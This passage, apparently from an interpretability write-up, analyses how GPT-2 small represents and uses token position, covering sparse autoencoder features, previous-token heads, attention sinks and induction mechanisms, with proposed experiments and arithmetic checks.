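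However, comparing the Llama autoencoders with Bloom's would not isolate the effect of the position scheme. Llama is much larger than GPT-2, its autoencoders have a different design, and their 1,024-token contexts offer far more variety than Bloom's 128-token contexts. A controlled comparison would train identical autoencoders on two models that differ only in their position scheme.

A larger error late in a text also doesn't have to come from the position scheme. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) finds that later tokens are harder to reconstruct and suggests that the residual stream has more features there, which would make sense because the model has more text to draw on. The pattern also depends on what the autoencoder reconstructs. *Gemma Scope* (2024) measured the error at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, also a rotary model. For attention outputs, the error rises with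 position but is almost flat after 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then slowly declines.

### Deeper layers of GPT-2

Evidence of positional features beyond layer 0 is more scattered. Farrell's features for head 11 of layer 4 are one example, and head 2 of layer 2 gave similar results. But these autoencoders describe the queries and keys of heads that depend on position, so they don't show how common such features are in the residual stream.

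*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* examines all twelve layers, using autoencoders trained on the full 1,024 positions. The average activation over all features oscillates with position, completing two cycles in most layers and four in layers 1 to 3. Zeroing or shuffling the position embeddings removes the oscillation, so they must be its source. Both changes also worsen GPT-2's predictions, so the test isolates the cause less well than it could.

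The post speculates that the doubled frequency is connected with positional features and position neurons in the early layers. A simpler explanation is possible. If a dictionary has two features for opposite sides of the same direction, their activations add up to

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-\cos\theta) = |\cos\theta|$$

which goes through two cycles for every turn of the helix. The autoencoder could therefore double the frequency by itself. An average over thousands of features can't distinguish the two explanations, or show whether any single feature is purely positional.

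Some features that respond to position also carry other information. In another autoencoder for GPT-2 small, also with a 128-token context, three features that were active on 34% to 63% of tokens depended largely on position, but with enough scatter to suggest they also responded to something else. Another feature was strongest at the second token of a sentence and weaker at the next few, so it tracked position in the sentence rather than in the whole text.

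Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. They measured how well each feature's direction tracked the distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop. Features that track distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model, while those for sentences and paragraphs occur mainly before layer 10. Gemma 2 2B has these features even though it uses rotary embeddings, so GPT-2 could also have computed a positional feature in a deeper layer instead of carrying it over from $W_{pos}$. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) studies vision transformers with position embeddings and finds about 20 positional features that together cover the image grid.

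### Removing position before training

Since GPT-2's position signal is known, one could subtract it before training the dictionary and add it back after decoding:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{pos}_i + \mathrm{SAE}(x - \mathrm{pos}_i)$$

At layer 0, $\mathrm{pos}_i$ is the position embedding. Subtracting it leaves the token's vector, so the dictionary needs no positional features. In deeper layers, $\mathrm{pos}_i$ would be the positional component. Researchers could then study position directly as one curve, instead of reassembling it from a set of ranges.

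*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) provides a precedent by handling the current token's contribution separately, which leaves the learned features for other information. It does this because many features in sparse autoencoders merely identify the current token. In Bloom's autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, single tokens are enough to activate 76% of the features.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that removal would have the intended effect. They set the activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B to zero along the directions of all the frequently active features, then trained a new autoencoder. It had almost no frequently active features, whereas removing an equal number of rarer features did not have this effect. Setting a direction to zero also deletes any other information it carries, so subtracting the average activation at each position would remove less information.

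Subtracting the positional component would also help explain the failure on long texts. The component takes only 1,024 averages to measure, so one could train a dictionary on the first 128 positions and still subtract the right vector at position 900. If the errors in layers 1 to 4 then stayed low, that would mean unfamiliar positions had caused the failure, whereas a sharp rise would mean the cause was something else in long texts.

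Subtracting an average, however, removes only what is the same for every text. If an early neuron responds to commas only in the first 50 positions, its output depends on the token and the position together, so most of it would remain. A more thorough method would run GPT-2 twice on the same passage, starting once at position 0 and once at position 300, and train the dictionary on what the two runs have in common. That would also remove combined effects such as the comma neuron's, but it would hide any computation in which GPT-2 uses absolute position.

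## Interventions on how heads find the previous token

A previous-token head has to tell position 39 from position 40, so it is a good place to check whether GPT-2 uses the fine detail of its position embeddings. Experiments on GPT-2 small suggest that its main previous-token heads get much of what they need from the causal mask. They do not seem to work by matching the current position embedding to the one just before it, which would be the obvious design.

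In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than a token at any other distance, but how much more varies. The distance with the second-most attention gets 1% as much as the previous token in L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4), 18% in L5H6, and 33% in L2H2 and L3H3. In seven more heads, including L1H0, L2H4, L3H7 and L3H2, it gets between 43% and 52%. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also classes L4H11 as a previous-token head, based on all the features examined for it.

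### Coarser position embeddings

The main experiment replaces the rows of $W_{pos}$ with group averages. With groups of ten, for example, positions 40 to 49 all receive the mean of their ten rows. Groups of 5, 10 or 20 leave GPT-2's output almost unchanged, and performance starts to break down at group sizes of around 50 to 100.

One test prompt asks the model several times to repeat a quoted string exactly, and the last string is "apple orange". GPT-2 gives more than 99% probability to "apple" (or a variant of it) as the next word. If the last string is "orange apple", it gives more than 99% to "orange". Both results hold after the averaging, even though neighbouring words then mostly share a position embedding. The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 also look nearly the same as before.

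On an idealised helix, averaging position embeddings in groups of ten moves each one by at most 4.5 positions along the curve, or 0.55 units on a circle of radius 10. With groups of 100, some move by 6 units. Small groups therefore leave the slow rotation almost intact but remove much of the finer detail. For example, a faint circle that turned once every eight positions would keep less than a fifth of its radius. The three main previous-token heads evidently don't need such fast waves, although these had seemed a plausible basis for finding the previous token.

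Two heads in layer 0, L0H4 and L0H7, do change, so they probably use the fine detail. Both attend mostly to nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues also found that L0H7's content-content term favours pairs of tokens that form a word, such as " sap" and "iens". The averaging could so interfere with joining word pieces, though the nearly unchanged output suggests that other heads can compensate.

The evidence consists of a few prompts and plots of attention over 50-token stretches of text. Measuring the average loss over many texts would show whether the damage is negligible or just too small to see in these examples.

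### Order from the causal mask

If ten neighbouring tokens start with the same position embedding, the model needs another way to order them. The causal mask provides one, because each token can attend to one more token than its predecessor can. If a head attends evenly to everything up to the current token, its output varies with the number of tokens it can attend to.

Suppose the position signal is just the position number, averaged in groups of ten, so tokens 0 to 9 carry 4.5 and tokens 10 to 19 carry 14.5. A head that attends evenly to the current token and all earlier ones outputs 7.83 at position 14 and 8.25 at position 15, although both tokens carry 14.5. With the original numbers it would output 7 and 7.5, so averaging only reduces the step from 0.5 to about 0.42. Within the first group, the output is always 4.5, so the head can't tell positions apart unless it has some other cue,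 such as the unusual vector at position 0.

In GPT-2 small, the post *positional kernels of attention heads* finds nearly uniform attention in L0H5 and L0H11, slowly fading attention in most other layer 0 heads, and many layer 1 heads whose attention hardly depends on content. Some of these heads may help write the positional component that later layers read. The five heads in which Adler and colleagues found a second position code (L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7) are also candidates. But the averaging experiment doesn't identify which heads produce the signal.

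The causal mask alone can give small models position information, even without position embeddings. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained such models on tasks like reversing a string of digits. They measured how often a vector was more similar to the closer of two earlier vectors. This happened about half the time for the token embeddings, as expected by chance, but at least 80% of the time after one attention layer. Vectors also tended to be more similar to closer ones in untrained models.

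The reason is that neighbouring averages have nearly the same ingredients. If the token vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between the average of the first $n$ and the average of the first $n+m$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+m}}$$

For $n = 10$, this is 0.953 one step away and 0.913 two steps away. For $n = 500$, the values are 0.9990 and 0.9980, which are much harder to tell apart. The inputs in these tasks were typically only 9 to 22 tokens long, so the results provide little evidence about position 500.

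*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also finds that models with a causal mask but no position encoding could learn a preference for the start of a sequence but not for its end, while models with sine and cosine encodings or rotary embeddings could learn both. GPT-2 therefore seems to need $W_{pos}$ for a token's approximate place in the text, while the mask can supply the order of its neighbours. This would explain why groups of ten are harmless but groups of 100 are not.

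A second experiment sets attention to the previous token to zero at every fifth position, in all heads of layers 0 to 3, and leaves $W_{pos}$ intact. This disturbs the attention pattern of L4H11, so L4H11 must depend on something that earlier heads carry forward from the previous token.

The broad heads are unlikely to be the main cause. At position 40, a head that attends evenly gives the previous token only 1/41 of its attention, or 2.4%, so blocking that attention would hardly change the head's output. Blocking has a much larger effect on early heads that concentrate on the previous token, such as L2H2 and L3H3.

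### A slope, a mask and a penalty

The raw attention scores of L2H2, before the causal mask, suggest how these early heads work. Around the current position, later tokens score higher than earlier ones, including the future tokens that the mask will remove. The exception is the current token, which scores lower than its neighbours. After the mask removes the future tokens, the previous token has the highest score.

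The rising scores could come from the helix that the positional component forms at layer 2. A query can use the helix in two ways. If it points at the current position $s$, the scores follow the flat top of a cosine, and in the idealised helix the previous token scores only 0.0075 less than the current one. If the query instead points along the tangent, the direction in which the circle is moving at $s$, the score for a source at position $t$ is

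$$R^2\sin\omega(t-s)$$

Each step back now lowers the score by about 1.23, which is 163 times as large a difference as before. The size matters because words also affect the score. In L0H7, for instance, Kamoda and colleagues found that one term tends to be larger for rare words at any position (its correlation with word frequency is −0.68).

The tangent works well only for nearby tokens. In the idealised helix, the sine falls for 128 tokens going back, then rises to its maximum 384 tokens back, so in a long text the head would attend there. The helix's straight axis can prevent this if it contributes about a fifth of the slope at the current position, which keeps the scores of all distant tokens well below that of the previous token.

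The near-linear term that Kamoda and colleagues measured in layer 0 is a slope of this kind. It comes from the constant query bias, so it doesn't require the query to follow the tangent. Rising scores in L2H2 are therefore good evidence for a slope but weaker evidence for the tangent. Measuring the head's scores over several hundred positions could distinguish the two explanations, because the tangent produces a wave and the constant bias produces a nearly straight line.

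The last ingredient is the low score of the current token. L2H2 appears to penalise any token that matches the current one, which the content-content term can do without using position. Suppose that scores, after the division by 8, fall by $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) with each step back. The softmax then gives each token a third of the weight of the token after it. If the penalty removes the current token completely, the remaining weights are in the proportions

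$$1 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac19 + \cdots = \tfrac32$$

The previous token therefore gets two thirds of the attention. The token before it gets two ninths, or 33% as much, which is the ratio measured for L2H2 and L3H3.

A finite penalty works almost as well, but it does worse when words repeat. The third and fourth rows below use a penalty of $\ln 27$, or about 3.3.

| Case | Current token | Previous token | Two back | All earlier |
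|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 66.7% | 22.2% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Current token excluded | 0% | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Penalty of ln 27 | 6.9% | 62.1% | 20.7% | 10.3% |
| Same penalty, previous token identical to current | 17.1% | 5.7% | 51.4% | 25.7% |

In the last row, the penalty also applies to the previous token, and the head attends mostly to the token before that one. Real attention patterns show the same error where a token occurs twice in a row. A head that matched positions alone would not make this error, so the error is evidence for the penalty.

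Work on positional kernels gives the slope some independent support. A head's positional kernel is the attention pattern it would produce if only the positional part of the keys counted. The post on positional kernels estimates that part by averaging each head's keys at every position over about 500 texts, then applies a query and the softmax to get the kernel. Many heads in layers 2 to 4 have local kernels, which fall off sharply with distance and keep much the same shape across queries. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) finds the same for layer 0, where the kernels depend only weakly on the current token.

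These kernels leave out the penalty because it depends on content. If the proposed mechanism is right, the kernel of an early previous-token head should peak at the current token, and the penalty should shift the head's actual attention one step back. Song and Zhong's finding that the position-position term often peaks at the current token is compatible with this prediction.

The slope also spreads some of these heads' attention to tokens near the previous one. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK". They found that L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11 help carry information from the capital letter of one word to that of the next. Each word is split into two tokens, its capital and the remainder, so the two capitals are two tokens apart. The information could move in two steps of one token each, or an early head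 could carry it directly, using the roughly 20% of its attention that goes two tokens back.

### L4H11 as a combination of earlier heads

The raw scores of L4H11, by contrast, peak at the previous token instead of dipping at the current one. The proposed explanation is that L4H11 combines signals from at least six earlier heads that all have the dip (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7). Each of these heads adds information about the previous token to the residual stream at the current one, and L4H11 can attend to the token that matches this information.

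A head that aggregates the outputs of several others can have sharper attention than they do. Suppose the score that L4H11 assigns to a source token is proportional to the total attention that the six heads gave it. If each head gave 67% to the previous token and 22% to the one before that, the totals are 4.00 and 1.33. With a constant of proportionality of 1.73, the scores differ by 4.6, which gives an attention ratio of 100 to 1 after the softmax, about the same as L4H11's. Using several heads would also help when a particular word causes one of them to make a mistake. How L4H11 actually reads their outputs is unknown.

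The best evidence for this explanation comes from repeating the averaging deeper in the network. This version averages the positional component in groups of ten, immediately before the head under study.

| | L2H2 | L4H11 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | rise with position, dip at the current token | peak at the previous token |
| $W_{pos}$ averaged in groups of ten | almost no change | almost no change |
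| Positional component averaged just before the head | severe damage | little damage |

The slope explains the damage to L2H2. After the averaging, all tokens in a group have the same positional score, so the head divides its attention evenly among the earlier tokens of the current group. The first token of a group has no earlier tokens in its group, so it attends evenly to the ten tokens of the previous group. In the example with a slope of $\ln 3$ and the current token excluded, the previous token's average share of attention falls from 67% to 29%.

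Averaging $W_{pos}$ doesn't have this effect, presumably because layers 0 and 1 restore the order of the neighbours before L2H2 reads it. The early heads have already identified the previous token by layer 4, so a coarse positional component is enough for L4H11. L4H11 has no dip of its own but also makes mistakes at repeated tokens, as one would expect if the error came from the earlier heads.

L4H11 seems to do little besides attend to the previous token. Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, replaced the computed attention of selected heads with a fixed pattern that depends only on distance. Seven heads in GPT-2 small qualified for replacement, including L4H11. Replacing the six strongest raised perplexity by 0.3%, and adding the seventh, L0H4, brought the increase to 2.5%. L2H2 and L3H3 did not qualify, perhaps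 because repeated words and other content affect them more. The test shows what L4H11 contributes but not how it finds the previous token, because the fixed pattern bypasses that mechanism.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies *indirect object identification*, in which GPT-2 works out which of two people receives something. It reports that L4H11 behaves almost identically in the full model and in an isolated circuit that omits most other heads. This does not necessarily contradict the aggregator explanation, because the circuit keeps L2H2, one of the six proposed inputs. Such circuits also usually replace an omitted head's output with its average over similar prompts, and if the prompts have the same layout, that average can still contain position information.

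### Redirecting L4H11

Another experiment tests how later layers use L4H11's output. The prompt again asks GPT-2 to repeat quoted strings, and the last string is "ninja turtle pirate". After "ninja" in the reply, GPT-2 predicts "turtle" with 99% probability.

The intervention redirects L4H11 so that its output marks "pirate" instead of "turtle" as the word that follows "ninja", and it doubles that output. GPT-2 then gives "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%. An induction head that relied on this mark would produce this result.

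Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, possibly because later heads also read the output of the earlier previous-token heads, which still marks "turtle" as the word after "ninja". The experiment therefore shows that L4H11 can redirect copying when its signal is strong enough, but not that copying depends on L4H11 alone. It uses a single prompt, and a useful control would be to redirect and double another head in the same way.

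### Matching adjacent positions

The aggregator explanation assumes that a head cannot easily raise the previous token's score by itself, but in principle it can, if its query-key matrix rotates the circle by one step. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, argues that previous-token heads in models with learned position embeddings can work this way, by matching adjacent position vectors. The averaging experiments are evidence against this mechanism in L4H11, because the head still attends to the previous token when ten neighbouring tokens have the same positional component and would all match equally well.

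Li's own measurements separate a head's query-key matrix $M$ into two parts:

$$M_S = \tfrac12(M + M^T), \qquad M_A = \tfrac12(M - M^T)$$

Swapping the two tokens leaves the score from the symmetric part $M_S$ unchanged and flips the sign of the score from the antisymmetric part $M_A$. A penalty on identical tokens can be entirely symmetric, but the tangent mechanism requires the antisymmetric part because $\sin\omega(t-s)$ changes sign when $s$ and $t$ are swapped.

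Removing the antisymmetric part of L4H11 raised the loss on an induction task by about 50%. This fits both explanations, since matching "the word before this one" to "this word" is also a one-way relation. Neither L2H2 nor L3H3 was among the five heads where the removal did the most harm. This is only weak evidence against the tangent mechanism, because other early heads could compensate for the loss of one. Li's intervention also left the query bias in place, since it lies outside $M$, and that bias can supply a slope too.

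Li also trained two-layer models with learned position embeddings on a task that requires induction. They normally formed the circuit after 600 steps. When a penalty suppressed the antisymmetric part, they needed 1,740 steps on average but reached the same final performance. The penalised models combined a symmetric preference for nearby positions with the causal mask. Since training can produce the same behaviour in more than one way, the other sizes of GPT-2 may not share the mechanism proposed for GPT-2 small.

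A more direct test would measure how the matrix of L2H2 acts on the plane of the positional circle at layer 2. The tangent mechanism predicts a rotation of about a quarter turn, whereas matching adjacent positions predicts a rotation of a single step, which is less than one degree in the idealised helix.

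## Interventions on the attention paid to the first token

Unlike a previous-token head, an attention sink only requires heads to distinguish position 0 from other positions. In layers 3 to 10 of GPT-2 small, tokens in the second half of a short text give the first token more than half of their attention on average. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces this preference to the first row of $W_{pos}$. According to the paper, the MLP in layer 0 turns that row into very large values on a few channels, and the query biases and key weights of later heads increase attention to tokens with large values on those channels.

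### A score that does not depend on the query

Queries and keys in GPT-2 include learned biases. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors that a head reads at the current position and the source position, the score before division by 8 is

$$(x_iW_Q + b_Q)(x_jW_K + b_K)^T = x_iW_QW_K^Tx_j^T + x_iW_Qb_K^T + b_QW_K^Tx_j^T + b_Qb_K^T$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every source, so they cancel in the softmax. The first compares the two tokens. The third,

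$$\Delta_j = b_QW_K^Tx_j^T$$

depends on the source but not on the query. If $\Delta_j$ is high, position $j$ attracts attention from every later token, whatever that token is.

For a given head, $b_QW_K^T$ is a fixed list of 768 weights, so $\Delta_j$ is a weighted sum of the source's channels. In most heads of layer 0, $\Delta_j$ rises almost linearly with position, which favours recent tokens, but head 5 favours the first position, according to *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in layers 3 to 10, $\Delta_j$ is far higher at position 0 than anywhere else.

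A moderately higher score is enough to make the first token an attention sink in a short text, but a strong sink in a long text needs a larger difference. Suppose a head gives 29 tokens the same score and the first token a score 3.6 higher, after the division by 8. The first token then gets 56% of the attention. Among 1,000 tokens, the same difference would give it less than 4%.

### Three very large channels

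The position embedding enters the residual stream directly, and it also changes what the layer-0 MLP adds. Ran-Milo and colleagues combine the two contributions in what they call the effective positional encoding:

$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}_0(p_i)$$

This is an approximation because it leaves out LayerNorm and attention and gives the MLP a position embedding without a token embedding. To check the approximation, they ran the MLP on each token's embedding with and without $p_i$ and compared the difference in the results with $\mathrm{EPE}_i$. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 0.

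That check also leaves out LayerNorm and attention. The median similarity fell to 0.76 when $\mathrm{EPE}_0$ was compared with the effect of $p_0$ on the whole of layer 0, so the direction of $\mathrm{EPE}_0$ accounts for about 58% of the squared length of the real effect. The approximation is good enough to identify the main channels, but it misses much of what the layer does.

In $\mathrm{EPE}_0$, channels 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the average channel. The weights in $b_QW_K^T$ also tend to be largest on these three channels. Across the heads of layers 3 to 10, the key computed from $\mathrm{EPE}_0$ points in much the same direction as the query bias, while the keys computed from other positions' EPEs tend to point away from it.

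Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, defined massive activations as values above 100 that are also roughly 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output. They found such values in many language models, but in GPT-2 only at the first token. Jack Dial's post *the curious case of the bos token* reports that channel 447 of GPT-2 small reaches about 3,000 at position 0. When Dial raised this channel slightly after LayerNorm, attention to the first token increased in 99.9% of the combinations of a head in layers 4 and later with a later position.

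When a vector has such a channel, its LayerNorm output barely depends on the other channels. If one channel is 3,000 and the other 767 are near zero, the standard deviation is about 108. Before the learned gains, the large channel becomes 27.7, while an ordinary value of 5 becomes nearly zero. If a head's weight on the large channel is 1, that channel adds 27.7 to the score, or 3.5 after the division by 8. A score higher than the others by that much would give the first token 52% of the attention among 30 tokens.

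A channel value of 1,000 would work almost as well, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. This may be why the value's exact size is not very stable. When Dial continued training GPT-2 small, the largest value at position 0 fell from 3,000 to 1,000.

Dial's measurements don't fit the layer-0 account perfectly, because channel 447 makes its main jump in the layer-2 MLP. The layer-0 MLP might mark position 0 with moderately large values, which the layer-2 MLP then amplifies. Ran-Milo and colleagues observe that later MLPs process the position signal in a similar way, but they describe the effect as weaker than in layer 0. Skipping each of the two MLPs separately and recording channel 447 would show how much each contributes.

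### The ten conditions

To test the mechanism, Ran-Milo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 300 texts, 100 each from collections of film-review sentences, mathematical word problems and programming tasks. They cut every text to 40 tokens. For each condition, they measured the attention from the last 20 tokens to position 0, averaged over all heads in layers 3 to 10. They report similar results for other text lengths.

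| Condition | Attention to position 0 | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Key weights for three random channels set to zero | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| Raw position directions swapped in the layer-0 MLP output | 55.7% | 99.0% |
| Key weights for channels 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 36.7% | 65.2% |
| All MLPs skipped | 28.3% | 50.3% |
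| Query biases set to zero | 25.1% | 44.7% |
| All position embeddings removed | 9.9% | 17.5% |
| EPE directions swapped in the layer-0 MLP output | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| $p_0$ replaced with $p_1$ | 1.7% | 3.0% |

If a model had no sink and the last 20 tokens spread their attention evenly over all available positions, position 0 would still get 3.4% of that attention on average, or 6% of the baseline. The EPE swap therefore removes the preference for position 0 completely, and replacing $p_0$ with $p_1$ leaves the first token with only half of an even share.

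The sink survives almost unchanged when the token embedding at position 0 is set to zero, so it hardly depends on which word is there. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* connects the odd vector at position 0 with an end-of-text marker at the start of every prompt. Such a marker may have influenced $p_0$ during training, but the trained model produces a sink without it.

Removing all position embeddings weakens the sink less than replacing $p_0$ alone. This may be because $p_1$ marks the first token as being at a different position, while a missing embedding doesn't indicate any position. The causal mask still distinguishes the first token, which can attend only to itself. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* reports sinks at the first token in two-layer attention networks with a causal mask and no position encoding. Unlike those networks, however, GPT-2 small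 was never trained on inputs without position embeddings.

### What the two swaps change

The contrast between the two swaps looks like strong evidence that later layers use the processed signal and not the raw position embedding. The details make it weaker. Both swaps change only the output of the layer-0 MLP. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be that output at positions 0 and 1, and let $\hat u_0$ and $\hat u_1$ be vectors of length 1 in the directions to be swapped. With $\alpha = m_0\cdot\hat u_0$, the swap is

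$$m_0 \leftarrow m_0 - \alpha\hat u_0 + \alpha\hat u_1, \qquad m_1 \leftarrow m_1 + \alpha\hat u_0 - \alpha\hat u_1$$

In the EPE version, $\hat u_0$ points along $\mathrm{EPE}_0$. The three large channels dominate that direction, so $\alpha$ should be large, and the swap moves position 0's marker to position 1. Using another position instead of position 1 gave similar results. The table reports only attention to position 0, so it shows that this attention falls but not how much of it moves to the new position.

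In the raw version, $\hat u_0$ points along $p_0$. If the MLP writes little in that direction, $\alpha$ is small and the swap changes almost nothing. The swap also leaves $p_0$ in the residual stream. The 99.0% result confirms that swapping an arbitrary direction in the MLP output doesn't destroy the sink, but it can't show that later layers don't use the raw embedding. A better test would exchange $p_0$ and $p_1$ in the residual stream just after the layer-0 MLP reads them.

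### Why some of the sink remains

Three of the interventions that target the proposed mechanism leave between 45% and 65% of the sink in place. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that other, unidentified parts contribute to it.

The result for the three channels is the most surprising, because they are supposed to carry the signal. LayerNorm may explain it. Setting the channels' key weights to zero removes their large positive contribution to position 0's score, and LayerNorm has already reduced the other channels at that position to almost nothing. This leaves position 0 with a score near zero, apart from terms that cancel in the softmax. Dial found that the keys at later positions almost always point away from the usual direction of the queries, so their scores are probably negative and position 0 still has the highest score. If this explanation is right, deleting the three channels before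 LayerNorm should weaken the sink more than deleting their key weights.

A component common to the residual stream vectors may replace the query bias. In Dial's example, the vectors at different positions often have a cosine similarity above 0.5, so this component is large. The query weights turn it into a nearly constant vector, which can favour position 0 in the same way as $b_Q$.

The half of the sink that remains without any MLPs is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from the LayerNorm effect that Kamoda and colleagues proposed, which doesn't depend on MLPs. But removing all 12 MLPs changes GPT-2 so much that its heads may attend to the first token for reasons that play no role in the intact model.

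### An MLP that mostly disregards position

The layer-0 MLP produces a strong position signal even though its input weights hardly overlap with the main position directions, probably because the first row of the position table, $p_0$, is an outlier. The main directions describe the table as a whole, so they mostly reflect the 1,023 other rows. Even if $p_0$ were three times as long as each of them, it would contribute only 0.9% of the table's total squared size, so a direction that only position 0 uses would rank far below those of the helix. The MLP can therefore respond strongly to $p_0$ while being insensitive to the helix.

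It may also do so with only a few neurons, too few to show up in the overlap. Dial shows a similar pattern in the layer 2 MLP, where only a few active neurons produce most of the jump in channel 447. Nobody seems to have counted the neurons responsible in layer 0.

If the MLP's output doesn't depend on the helix, $\mathrm{MLP}_0(p_i)$ should be almost the same for all positions after the first few, and very different at position 0. Plotting the distance between $\mathrm{MLP}_0(p_i)$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_0(0)$ for all 1,024 positions would test this directly. Existing results offer some support, since position 0 is the only one whose EPE produces keys aligned with the query biases. If the hypothesis holds, the only positional information in the residual stream that the sink depends on is a single row of $W_{pos}$, and not the smooth curve through the other rows.

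### Sinks without these parts

Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that each part of this mechanism is dispensable, because other models have sinks without it. Many models have no query biases, and researchers have also found sinks in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without position encodings. The argument is about separately trained models, so it doesn't mean that one can remove a part from GPT-2 small and keep the sink (see the table).

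A model very close to GPT-2 can perform equally well without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 small on about 2 billion tokens each, and all three performed equally well. The standard version developed massive activations, as did one with an extra learned token at the start of every text. The third version gave each head an additional learned key $k'$ and value $v'$, which every token could attend to. Most attention went to these, and the massive activations disappeared. The massive activations persisted when $k'$ and $v'$ were fixed at zero, or when the head added a constant $v'$ to its output.

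Dial instead replaced the residual stream at position 0 with a learned vector after each MLP. The values stayed between −3 and 3, but the first token still received substantial attention. This is possible because the learned vectors concentrate on a few channels, so they can look much like a massive activation once LayerNorm removes the overall scale.

These experiments suggest that heads need somewhere to put attention they have no other use for, since the attention weights add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the value vectors at position 0 are much shorter than those elsewhere, so attending there adds little to the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this reading. Learned key biases moved the sink away from the first token, even when they contributed nothing to the values, while value biases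 alone did not. Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how GPT-2 small builds its sink but leave open what the sink is for.

The behaviour therefore transfers to other models, but only some stages of the circuit have counterparts there. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit in which two transformer blocks identify position 0 from the asymmetry of the causal mask and amplify its vector into a long, fixed one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activations of the first token mainly to the MLP of one layer. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the start token determines the vector at position 0 in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Many of these models may have an MLP that produces a very long vector, though the cue that identifies the first token differs between them.

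The GPT-2 result is of limited use for other models. Setting the query biases to zero more than halves the sink in GPT-2 small, but this can't help in a model without query biases. Training a model without them may not prevent a sink either, because the model could learn to produce one using other components. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested only the smallest GPT-2, so the larger GPT-2 models may use a different circuit.

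## Position in the circuits for copying and for naming the indirect object

Copying could need far more position information than the attention sink, which needs one row of the position table, or previous-token heads, which need the order of nearby tokens. When GPT-2 repeats a phrase from hundreds of tokens earlier, an induction head has to find the right place in the text, and it could do so by using position vectors as addresses. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some heads in GPT-2 work this way, and call the method "pointer arithmetic".

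### Two ways to find the next token

In the earlier "Mrs Tanaka" example, suppose the first "Mrs" is at position 40, "Tanaka" at 41 and the second "Mrs" at 600. The induction head at 600 should attend to 41. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer can't do this because "Tanaka" and the second "Mrs" start out with no information in common. An earlier head has to add shared information to either "Tanaka" or the second "Mrs". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes both options in terms of token and position vectors.

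| | Key version | Pointer version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | previous-token head at 41 | duplicate-token head at 600 |
| Why it attends to 40 | 40 is one place back | 40 holds the same token |
| What it copies | the token "Mrs" | the position vector $p_{40}$ |
| Induction head's query at 600 | the token "Mrs" | $p_{40}$, moved on by one |
| Matching key at 41 | the copied "Mrs" | $p_{41}$ |

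Duplicate-token heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. GPT-2 small has three in layer 0, according to *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*.

The key version uses position only to find the previous token, which a rotary model can do inside the attention head. The pointer version needs position information in the residual stream, because the duplicate-token head must copy it from one token to another. Olsson and colleagues say their models can't use the pointer version because those models don't add position to the residual stream.

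A model without position embeddings could in principle recover absolute positions. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs a three-layer transformer with no position encoding. The first layer computes each token's position and writes it into the residual stream, the second acts as a previous-token head, and the third acts as an induction head. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

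### A pointer on a helix

The idealised helix makes "moved on by one" easy to compute. A single matrix turns the circle by one step:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega & -\sin\omega\\ \sin\omega & \cos\omega\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}R\cos\omega t\\ R\sin\omega t\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}R\cos\omega(t+1)\\ R\sin\omega(t+1)\end{pmatrix}$$

It works for every $t$. The height along the axis must also rise by $c$, which the query bias can add. If the pointer holds $p_j$, the score for a source at position $s$ is then

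$$R^2\cos\omega(s-j-1) + c^2(j+1)s$$

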